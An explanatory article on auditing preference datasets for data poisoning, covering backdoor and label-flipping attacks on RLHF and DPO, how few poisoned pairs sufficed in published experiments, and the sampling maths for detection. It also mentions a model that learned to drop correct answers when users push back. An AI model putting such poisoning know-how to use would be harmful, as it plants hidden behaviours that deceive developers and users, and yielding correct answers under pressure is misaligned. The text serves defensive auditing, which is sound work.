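# How many samples does it take to audit a preference dataset for rare poisoned items

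## What is a poisoned preference pair, and what would an audit certify?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that the resulting model tends to reproduce whatever that text contained, including harmful speech. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into a usable assistant. Much of post-training uses comparisons, in which a person or another model looks at two answers to the same request and records which one is better. A preference dataset is a file of such comparisons, often a hundred thousand or more.

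Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves, and an attacker can do this to a preference dataset. An auditor can have experts read some of the comparisons, but seldom all of them. How many they need to read depends on what the auditor hopes to conclude about the unread ones.

### Preference pairs and how they train a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking one answer as better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a harmless example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with each sentence starting with the letter g. The preferred answer begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule. The other answer, written by a model that was not shown the rule, begins "In circles bright" and breaks it. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has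 to be better than the other, so a model can learn from a pair even if both answers are right or both are wrong. A label favouring a poor answer is therefore not, by itself, a sign of tampering.

The older way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The chance that answer a beats answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers marked as winners get high probabilities. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

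Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a version that uses the same formula but replaces the score r(a) with β·log(π(a)/μ(a)), where π(a) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer a, μ(a) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

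Under either method, the mark decides which answer comes first in the subtraction, so swapping the mark makes training on that pair push the model the opposite way. The formula does not depend on who made the mark or why.

### Three forms of poisoning

A poisoned pair is a preference pair that someone has added or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. The definition depends on intent, so a pair that a tired annotator mislabels by mistake is not poisoned, even though it may look identical to one that an attacker mislabels deliberately.

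The simplest poisoned pair is a flipped one, in which the attacker swaps the winner but leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged. Yang and colleagues stress that this attacker can only alter existing comparisons and can't change the dataset's size. Flipping can still be useful to an attacker. In earlier work that Baumgärtner and colleagues describe, researchers flipped selected pairs so that longer answers won, and the final model became more long-winded.

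An attacker who can add pairs has more freedom, because they can also choose the prompts and answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues added pairs that rewarded favourable or unfavourable mentions of a chosen company or group. The added answers closely resembled the honest ones in wording and meaning, so a reader would see, for example, a decent answer that mentioned a soft drink.

The remaining form plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that a trained model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The trigger may be a rare word, a turn of style or an ordinary name. In the poisoned pairs, the prompt contains the trigger and the answer the attacker wants is marked as preferred. A model trained on these pairs can behave normally in every test without the trigger. Backdoor pairs may be new or altered, so this category overlaps with the other two. An artificial trigger word is visibly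 odd, and Baumgärtner and colleagues think defenders can find such words easily. The only visible sign of a flipped mark is a questionable judgement, which is also common in honest preference data.

### How large the datasets are, and who supplies them

Current preference datasets range from tens of thousands of pairs to several hundred thousand. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 human-annotated pairs. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset from 2022, still widely used, has about 169,000, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026). *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) used 195,123 examples in its DPO stage. TuluDPO, one of five open datasets compared in *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), has 272,898 pairs. Developers also merge datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025)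 lists a mixture of eight public sources that totals roughly 796,000 pairs. The running example here, a dataset of 100,000 pairs, is an ordinary size.

The suppliers behind these numbers vary widely. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the data company Scale AI and the translation firm Translated managed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Lambert describes a smaller commercial contract that cost around $500,000, with the vendor delivering weekly batches over about six weeks. Other datasets involve no human judgement of single answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the 260,000 DPO pairs used to train one version of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model. In 125,000 pairs, a large model wrote the winning answer and a much smaller one wrote the losing answer. For another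 125,000, a GPT model judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are synthetic conversations of several turns. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), explains that models of different ability are paired because their answers show a visible gap in quality, and the new model learns from that gap.

A malicious pair can therefore enter at several points. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note that most post-training data come from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access. They count employees among the most likely threats and want developers to scrutinize data from outside vendors especially closely. They also note that users without inside access can coax bad answers out of a deployed model and reward them with a thumbs-up, which the developer may later train on. Anyone who controls a copy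 of a public dataset can change it before others download it. Where a model acts as judge, anyone who has tampered with it controls its judgments. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than pre-training data, because companies know that attackers try to poison public web text but may underestimate the threat from insiders later on.

### The vocabulary of an audit

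Suppose the auditor draws pairs at random, without drawing any pair twice, and an expert reads each one to look for poison. The following terms describe this audit.

| Term | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Pairs in the dataset | 100,000 |
| D | Poisoned pairs in the dataset | 250, unknown to the auditor |
| Contamination rate | D divided by N | 0.25% |
| n | Pairs checked | The number to work out |
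| Target count, D* | Smallest number of poisoned pairs that the audit is designed to catch | 250 |
| Miss probability | Chance that the audit passes a dataset holding D* poisoned pairs or more | At most 5% |
| Detection power | One minus the miss probability | At least 95% |
| Sensitivity | Chance that a reviewer who checks a poisoned pair recognises it | 100% for a reviewer who never errs |

The dataset determines D, but the auditor chooses D* and should base it on how few poisoned pairs could do harm. For a rough sense of scale, *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that succeeded with 0.5% and even 0.3% of the preference data. Sensitivity depends on both the reviewer and the poison, so the same expert may recognise nearly every nonsense trigger but hardly any flipped marks.

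### Estimating, detecting and finding

People tend to treat three different jobs as one when they talk about "checking the data."

Estimating an error rate gives the approximate share of pairs that are wrong, with a margin of error, which helps a buyer decide whether to pay for a batch or retrain the annotators. Detection only determines whether the dataset holds a harmful number of poisoned pairs. One confirmed case of deliberate tampering is enough to conclude that it does, even if the auditor doesn't know how many more there are. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, make the same distinction for ordinary labelling errors. They recommend acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection that sets how many items to check and how many bad ones lead to rejection. In their comparison, accepting or rejecting a batch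 took up to 50% fewer checks than estimating its error rate with similar guarantees.

Finding every poisoned pair is far harder than either, and random sampling is impractical for it. In the running example, a flawless reviewer who reads a random 99,000 of the 100,000 pairs has only about an 8% chance of seeing all 250 poisoned ones. An auditor who wants to clean a dataset, rather than decide whether to trust it, has to read every pair or have some way of knowing where to look.

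### Why ordinary quality checks do not settle the question

Dataset makers do check their work. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) mentions two common controls on annotation platforms: test items with known answers, and trust scores for each annotator. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people mark each pair, kept the three marks that agreed best and discarded pairs on which even those three disagreed widely. This protects against one malicious annotator, whom honest colleagues will usually outvote. It protects much less against someone who writes the prompts and answers, and not at all against someone who edits the file after the annotators have finished. An attacker can also pass the test items by answering them honestly, then mislabel other pairs.

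Sampling checks look more like an audit, but they are usually designed to measure error rates of a few per cent. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed published datasets and found that only 18% of those with human annotation reported an error rate. The median rate was 6%, and the median sample was 200 items. A 6% error rate estimated from 200 items has a margin of about plus or minus three percentage points, while only 0.25% of the pairs in the running example are poisoned. A random sample of 200 pairs from that dataset would contain no poisoned pairs about 61% of the time.

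A larger sample solves this problem, but an error rate still combines sabotage with honest mistakes and differences of taste. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of 1,331 legal preference pairs, people marked 5% of the pairs again, double-blind, with agreement of around 80%. Rechecking 5% of a 100,000-pair dataset would cover 5,000 pairs, including 12 or 13 poisoned ones on average, which is plenty for detection. But at 80% agreement, about 1,000 pairs would be disputed, and a check that recorded only the percentage would not distinguish the poisoned pairs from the rest. Disagreement on this scale is normal. When Djuhera and colleagues ran an independent reward model over five open DPO datasets, it matched the recorded mark in only 70–80% of pairs in four of them. A carelessly marked dataset with no poisoned pairs can therefore easily have a higher error rate than a carefully marked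 one with a backdoor.

### The wording of the certificate

An audit for poison that finds nothing can support a statement of this form:

> If at least D* pairs were poisoned, this audit would have caught one with probability 95%.

"Caught one" means that the reviewer recognised at least one poisoned pair in the sample. The 95% comes from the auditor's random draw, so it holds wherever the attacker put the poison in the file, as long as every pair had the same chance of selection.

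The statement is conditional, so it does not mean that a dataset that passes is 95% certain to be clean. If a supplier planted 250 poisoned pairs in every dataset, five in a hundred of those datasets would pass the audit, and all five would be poisoned. The probability that a passing dataset is clean also depends on how often such datasets are poisoned to begin with, and the sample contains no information about that. Even specialists get this wrong. Klie and colleagues correctly define the consumer's risk, β, as the probability of accepting a bad batch, but then write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of β".

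The certificate also does not cover attacks smaller than the target count. Larger attacks are easier to catch, so a plan that works for 250 poisoned pairs also works for 2,500. But a plan that barely reaches a 95% chance of detecting 250 poisoned pairs would miss an attack with 50 about 55% of the time.

A certificate is incomplete unless it states the reviewer sensitivity it assumes, and for some kinds of unwanted influence no reasonable figure exists. Blank and colleagues studied how often Olmo 3 drops a correct answer when a user pushes back. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, yet they found no pair in the training data that showed the behaviour, and automatically filtering up to 60,000 pairs had little effect. The trait came from the models that wrote the answers. In the half of the data where one model wrote every winner and another wrote every loser, the first model was 22.5 times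 more prone to the behaviour than the second. Each answer looked neutral on its own, and the signal was spread over the whole dataset. This was unintended, but someone who could choose the answer-writing models could presumably do it on purpose, and D would then have no clear value because no single pair is the bad one. Banerjee and Aarne cite a deliberate attack in which a model acting as judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after being told exactly how the attack worked. Sensitivity to such poison is close to zero, and reading more pairs does not help.

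## How few poisoned pairs are enough to do harm?

The target count, D*, depends on how poisoned pairs affect a trained model, so statistics can't supply it. Finding it requires deliberately poisoning a dataset, training a model on it and measuring what changes. In experiments on preference data since 2023, attacks have worked with anywhere from about two hundred to several thousand poisoned pairs. Nearly all of these results are reported as shares of one particular dataset, so it isn't clear what they imply for a dataset of another size.

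### The first experiments

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used about 42,500 pairs from the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's dataset and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned pairs contained a trigger word and marked the more harmful answer as better. They measured the reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gave the harmless answer the higher score. With 212 poisoned pairs, or 0.5% of the data, accuracy on prompts containing the trigger fell from 75% to 44%, which is worse than chance. With 4% poisoned, it fell to about 30%. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy held up even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

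The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained it against the poisoned reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. The backdoor reliably survived this step only when about 5% of the pairs (roughly 2,100) were poisoned. Fewer were enough if training made more passes over the data, or if the attack covered a single harmful topic. Corrupting the reward model therefore took about a tenth as many poisoned pairs as corrupting the finished assistant. The smaller figure matters to an auditor certifying data for reward models that other developers will reuse.

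Baumgärtner and colleagues, whose attack promoted or disparaged companies and groups without any trigger, used similar numbers. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs to 44,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%) and 3,500 to 349,000 taken from Reddit votes (1%). The 5.1% they also report is the poisoned share of the example answers in an earlier training step, not of the preference pairs. The poisoned reward models ranked the attacker's answer above the dataset's own preferred answer in 88% of cases for the Anthropic data, compared with 22% for the clean model, and in 90% for the Reddit data, compared with 65%. In most of the experiments, one round of training the language model against the poisoned reward model doubled how often it produced the kind of mention the attacker wanted.

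DPO seems easier to poison than PPO. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained three 7-billion-parameter models on the same 42,537 pairs of harmlessness data. Their main result is that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to implant a backdoor, compared with at least 4% for PPO. The table gives GPT-4's average harmfulness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for Llama 2's answers after five passes over the data.

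| Share poisoned | Poisoned pairs | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen for their influence on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 1,700 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

At 0.5%, only the attacker who chose the pairs carefully had any effect, and that attacker's rating was just 2.1 after two passes instead of five. The ratings in the random column drop between 4% and 5%, which gives some idea of the noise. To choose well, the attacker needed a copy of the model, and the most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models. An attacker who can't guess which model the developer will train would presumably lose much of this advantage.

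Flipping preference labels without a trigger was far less efficient. In tests on the Mistral model, carefully chosen flips in 25% of the data had about the same effect as random flips in 50%. Since 25% would be more than 10,000 pairs, an audit large enough to find backdoor poisoning is also large enough to find this attack, provided reviewers can recognise the flips.

### How much the model and the trigger matter

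*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) held the poisoned share constant and changed the model. The team trained 22 models with DPO. In one set of tests, they poisoned 3% of Anthropic's full dataset, roughly 5,000 pairs, so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular company, politician or political topic. Such mentions rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point for one model (Yi-1.5-9B) and 82 points for another (Qwen-1.5-14B). Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. Changing only the trigger phrase increased the rise for Llama-3-8B from 6 points to 97.

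The harm also depended on the attacker's goal. In a second set of tests, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The trigger cut the models' helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but their honesty scores by no more than 12. So a number of poisoned pairs that does little harm in one experiment can't be assumed safe in another.

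A curve relating dose to effect would help more than single measurements, and Fu and colleagues tried to draw one. They varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the equation log f = a·r + b, where f is how often the model mentions the chosen name and r is the share of poisoned pairs. The fitted equation doesn't really support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. For Qwen-1.5-14B and one company, a is about 154 and b is −7.36. Assuming natural logarithms, 0.25% poison would raise the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.09%. But the equation shouldn't reassure an auditor either, because it predicts a frequency of about 6% at 3% poison, whereas the main experiment with the same model and company measured a rise of 65 percentage points.

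### Poison in more than one dataset

Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. An attacker may be able to reach both datasets. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this scenario with Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, again using Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. They measured how often the final model complied with a harmful request containing the trigger.

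For the smallest Qwen3 model, trained with DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs (about 640) gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% (about 850) gave 100%. When the attacker also poisoned 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data (22 or 23 examples), poisoning 1% of the preference pairs (about 425) was enough for 100%. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data, even at 4%, achieved nothing after clean DPO. If two auditors each checked one dataset, using a target count from experiments on that dataset alone, both could pass data that was dangerous in combination.

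With PPO, poisoning only the preference data had almost no effect even at 5%. This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's finding that about 5% was enough, possibly because they also included poisoned examples in their fine-tuning step, although they report that the attack also works without those examples.

Other recent experiments used larger shares of poisoned pairs, with mixed results. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, a 2-billion-parameter model gave the attacker's wrong answer, such as calling a red traffic light green, on up to 98% of test images. Several other combinations of model and task needed 5%. Every preference mark in the poisoned pairs was correct. Only the images were altered, so slightly that people would struggle to see the changes.

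At the other extreme, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. After training, the models ranked the attacker's answer higher in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but they only sometimes wrote such answers to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO can widen the probability gap between two answers without making the preferred one likely.

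### Does the number matter, or the share?

All of these experiments used one dataset or a few, so they can't show whether 212 poisoned pairs did harm because there were 212 of them or because they made up 0.5% of the data. Researchers long assumed that the harm depended on the share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, though not on preference data.

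In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues pre-trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the normal amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in total.

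The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, as gibberish is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents it rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that carried out the work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, concludes that such attacks may be more feasible than people had believed.

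Souly and colleagues found the same result in a smaller experiment on a different behaviour. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. Each poisoned example had less effect when many appeared in the same training steps, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

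They then tested supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to preference training, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. For Llama, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples but hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

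The figure of 250 should not be applied to preference pairs, because it comes from pre-training, where each poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens and the goal was gibberish. The fine-tuning result is also limited, because the clean data that Souly and colleagues increased consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. They kept the number of clean refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples, so the examples that directly opposed the attack never outnumbered the poisoned ones. In a preference dataset about harmlessness, by contrast, most of the honest pairs bear on the behaviour the attacker wants to change.

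Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples. Each paired a request containing the name Michael with a list of numbers written by a model under instructions to answer in German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples whose requests didn't contain the name, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

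Their explanation is that when a model is trained only on poisoned examples, the unusual behaviour could be tied to either the task or the trigger. Clean examples of the same task tie it to the trigger. Adding unrelated instructions weakened the effect, so the kind of clean data matters as well as the amount.

The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones led Gemma-3-4B to adopt a nineteenth-century persona in 77% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, it did so in 8%. These results again come from supervised fine-tuning, but a preference dataset contains a similar mixture to the one that strengthened the backdoor here, with many honest pairs that have the same format as the poisoned ones but lack the trigger.

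### What is known about preference data

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on preference pairs. A simple design would keep the number of poisoned pairs at, say, 200 and train on 20,000, then 100,000, then 500,000 honest ones. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of post-training, including Rando and Tramèr's and *PoisonBench*, never varied the mixture in this way. Nor do the later preference experiments described above, which either raise the share of poison within one dataset or test a single share. The closest comparison is between Baumgärtner and colleagues' two datasets, where 1% poison in the larger one worked about as well on the reward model as 4.6% in the smaller. This hints that the number of poisoned pairs matters, but the datasets differed in too many other ways to prove it.

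Theory doesn't settle the question either. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derive bounds on how many pairs an attacker must add to give a simplified model a chosen behaviour. Their upper bounds grow in proportion to the number of honest pairs. Yang and colleagues interpret this as showing that the attacker needs a number of poisoned pairs proportional to the dataset, but an upper bound only gives a number that is enough. This one is also very loose. In a simple case of RLHF, it is about seven poisoned pairs for every honest one. Showing that fewer wouldn't be enough requires a lower bound. The lower bound for DPO has the form c − n, where n is the number of honest pairs and c depends on how far the attacker wants to move the model. When n is larger than c, the bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out any number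 of poisoned pairs, however small.

Yang and colleagues' own bound for flipped marks is more informative. In their simplified version of DPO, the attacker must flip at least ‖g‖/(2β) marks, where g is the gradient of the training loss on the clean data, evaluated at the model the attacker wants. The size of g measures how strongly training on the clean data would move the model away from that target. Because g is a sum over the honest pairs, each pair that contradicts the attacker's aim tends to make it larger.

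This suggests, though Yang and colleagues don't claim it, that the number of poisoned pairs needed depends on the kind of attack. If the attacker wants to change how a model handles ordinary prompts, honest pairs about those prompts counteract the poisoned ones, so the number of poisoned pairs should have to grow with the dataset. If the trigger never occurs in the honest data, honest pairs may do little to counteract the poisoned ones however many there are, and a fixed number of poisoned pairs could be enough. The experiments loosely fit this explanation, since flips without a trigger needed a quarter of the data or more and backdoors needed far less. It remains a guess, because real networks don't separate triggers from topics so neatly.

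The difference is large in practice. The table shows results from the dataset of about 42,500 pairs, converted to equivalent numbers for the running example of 100,000.

| Attack | Result in about 42,500 pairs | Equivalent in 100,000 if the number matters | Equivalent in 100,000 if the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen for influence (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 212 (0.5%) | 212 | 500 |
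| DPO, random pairs, with poisoned fine-tuning data (Sanderson and colleagues) | 425 (1%) | 425 | 1,000 |
| DPO, random pairs only (Sanderson and colleagues) | 640 (1.5%) | 640 | 1,500 |
| PPO, random pairs (Rando and Tramèr) | 2,100 (5%) | 2,100 | 5,000 |

For a dataset of a million pairs, the two figures in the first row would be 212 and 5,000. If harm depends on the share of poisoned pairs, the auditor's sample can stay about the same size as datasets grow. But if it depends on their number, the auditor has to check more pairs to find a poisoned one, because the same few hundred make up a smaller part of a larger dataset.

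### Choosing the target count

An auditor who has to decide before anyone runs the missing experiment can work out how many poisoned pairs would do harm if the number matters and how many if the share matters, then use the smaller figure. The number gives the smaller figure for datasets larger than the one tested, and the share gives it for smaller datasets. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, for example, 0.5% is only 50. The auditor should also assume that the developer will use DPO, which on present evidence is the training method easiest to poison, unless the auditor knows otherwise. For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, this gives a starting point of 212 poisoned pairs.

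There are good reasons to assume a lower threshold. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, 43 poisoned pairs had no visible effect and 212 did. They report no results in between, so the threshold for that attack could be anywhere in that range. Published attacks may also use more flipped preference labels than they need. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can take any existing label-flipping attack and reduce the number of flips without losing the intended effect. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, poisoning other parts of the training data as well cut the share of poisoned pairs needed for complete success from 2% to 1%. Some models are far more vulnerable than others, and the developer may train one that nobody has tested. An auditor may also object to a backdoor that works one time in ten,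 which would not count as a success in most of these experiments.

No formula turns these considerations into a safety margin. Dividing 212 by two gives a target count of about 100, and dividing it by five gives about 43, the level at which Pathmanathan and colleagues saw no effect. Each halving of the target count roughly doubles the number of pairs to check, so the auditor can't just choose a tiny number to be safe. The certificate should name the experiment and the margin behind the target count, so that a reader can revise the conclusion when better evidence appears.

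The running example's figure of 250 poisoned pairs (0.25%) is a reasonable illustration because it lies between the two figures in the first row of the table, 212 and 500, and slightly below the 0.3% attack that *SAFER* cites. Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiment used the same number of documents, but it does not support this figure because a pre-training document is not a preference pair. The figure includes a safety margin of two relative to the 0.5% result if harm depends on the share of poisoned pairs, but no margin if harm depends on their number. No experiment described here has tested whether 250 poisoned pairs would harm a model trained on 100,000. For a dataset that will train a widely used model, a target count of 100 or even 50 would be easier to defend.

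## How many pairs must be checked if the reviewer never errs?

If a reviewer recognises every poisoned pair and never suspects an honest one, the audit can fail only when the sample happens to miss every poisoned pair. The required sample size can then be calculated by counting possible samples. In the running example, the reviewer has to read 1,190 of the 100,000 pairs. The auditor rejects the dataset if any pair in the sample is poisoned and passes it otherwise, a rule called a zero-acceptance plan. Real reviewers miss some poisoned pairs, so they have to read more.

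### Counting the samples that contain no poison

The auditor draws n different pairs from the N in the dataset, so that every possible set of n pairs is equally likely. There are C(N, n) such sets, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. If D pairs are poisoned, N − D are honest, and C(N − D, n) of the sets contain only honest pairs. The miss probability is the share of sets that contain no poison:

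P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

The chance that a random sample contains no poisoned pairs is a hypergeometric probability. If a dataset has ten pairs, two of them poisoned, and the auditor draws three at random, there are 120 possible samples. Of these, 56 contain no poisoned pairs, so the audit misses both poisoned pairs 46.7% of the time.

For 100,000 pairs, these counts run to thousands of digits, but most of the terms cancel. An easy way to see what remains is to follow the poisoned pairs instead of the sample. One poisoned pair stays out of the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, it occupies one of the unsampled places, so the next poisoned pair stays out with the slightly lower probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing through all D poisoned pairs gives

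P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

In the tiny dataset this is 7/10 × 6/9, which is 46.7% again. Treating every factor as equal to the first one gives a much simpler formula:

P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

This approximation slightly overstates the risk (49% in the tiny dataset), so it errs on the safe side. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, gave a more general version for checking manufactured parts, which reduces to this one when the inspector tolerates no defects.

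### From the miss probability to the sample size

Let β be the miss probability that the auditor will tolerate. Setting (1 − n/N)^D equal to β and solving for n gives

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

In the running example, 0.05^(1/250) is about 0.98809, so n is about 100,000 × 0.01191, or 1,191. The exact formula puts the miss probability at 5.008% for 1,189 pairs and 4.996% for 1,190, so 1,190 is the smallest sample that meets the 5% limit. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, addresses the same problem for elections and recommends replacing N with N − (D − 1)/2 in the approximation. This gives 1,189.7 here, which rounds up to the exact answer.

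Greater confidence takes fairly few extra checks. With the target count fixed at 250, a tolerated miss probability of 10% requires 916 checks, 5% requires 1,190, 1% requires 1,823 and 0.1% requires 2,722. Cutting the miss probability from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of fifty, multiplies the number of checks by only 2.3. Halving the target count to 125 while keeping the miss probability at 5% requires 2,367 checks, almost as many. An auditor with time for more checks usually gains more by lowering the target count than by raising confidence to 99.99% or 99.999%.

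### The rule of three

There is a better-known shortcut that needs only the contamination rate, p = D/N. It treats each check as an independent draw that has probability p of hitting poison, so n checks all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

n ≈ 3/p

For a contamination rate of 0.25%, the approximation gives 3/0.0025, or 1,200 checks, ten more than the exact answer. The numerator is 3 for a 5% risk of missing every poisoned pair and 4.6 for a 1% risk.

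People usually trace the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They used it in the opposite direction, to show that if none of n patients has suffered some complication, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied this to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the report, the results were still compatible with such outcomes in 4 of every 1,000 operations, or even in 12 of every 100. The 1983 article popularized the rule but probably wasn't the first to state it, since Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a note that Louis published in 1981.

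The same reasoning applies to software testing. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many under-age faces an age-estimation system should classify without a mistake before a regulator trusts it. It uses the formula before the last approximation, n = ln β / ln(1 − p), and gets 58.4, 597.6 and 1,496.3 for failure rates of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%. It rounds these up to 60, 600 and 1,500, the same figures that the rule of three gives.

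If an auditor never reads the same pair twice, the draws aren't independent, so the formula for independent draws is only approximate. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) points out that drawing without repeats is at least as good at finding a rare item, so the formula can overestimate the number of checks needed but not underestimate it. The size of the overestimate depends on how much of the dataset the auditor reads. Klie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the independent formula is acceptable when the sample is under a tenth of the whole, but they prefer the exact formula for drawing without repeats for annotation batches, which are often small.

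### How the target count drives the work

The table gives the smallest sufficient sample for a dataset of 100,000 pairs and a 5% miss probability.

| Target count, D* | Contamination rate | Pairs to check | Share of the dataset | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 596 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 250 | 0.25% | 1,190 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
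| 50 | 0.05% | 5,815 | 5.8% | 6,000 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,886 | 25.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 | 95% | 300,000 |

The rule of three is good enough for planning when the target is about 50 or more. Below that, it overestimates the number of pairs to check. At a target of 1, it gives 300,000 pairs for a dataset that contains only 100,000.

The poisoning experiments suggested 212 poisoned pairs as a starting point for a dataset of this size, and a 95% chance of catching at least one would require 1,402 checks. If only 43 pairs were poisoned, the number at which Pathmanathan and colleagues saw no effect, the same chance would require 6,729 checks. The median quality-control sample of 200 pairs has a 95% chance of catching one only when about 1,500 pairs are poisoned, far more than the DPO attacks needed.

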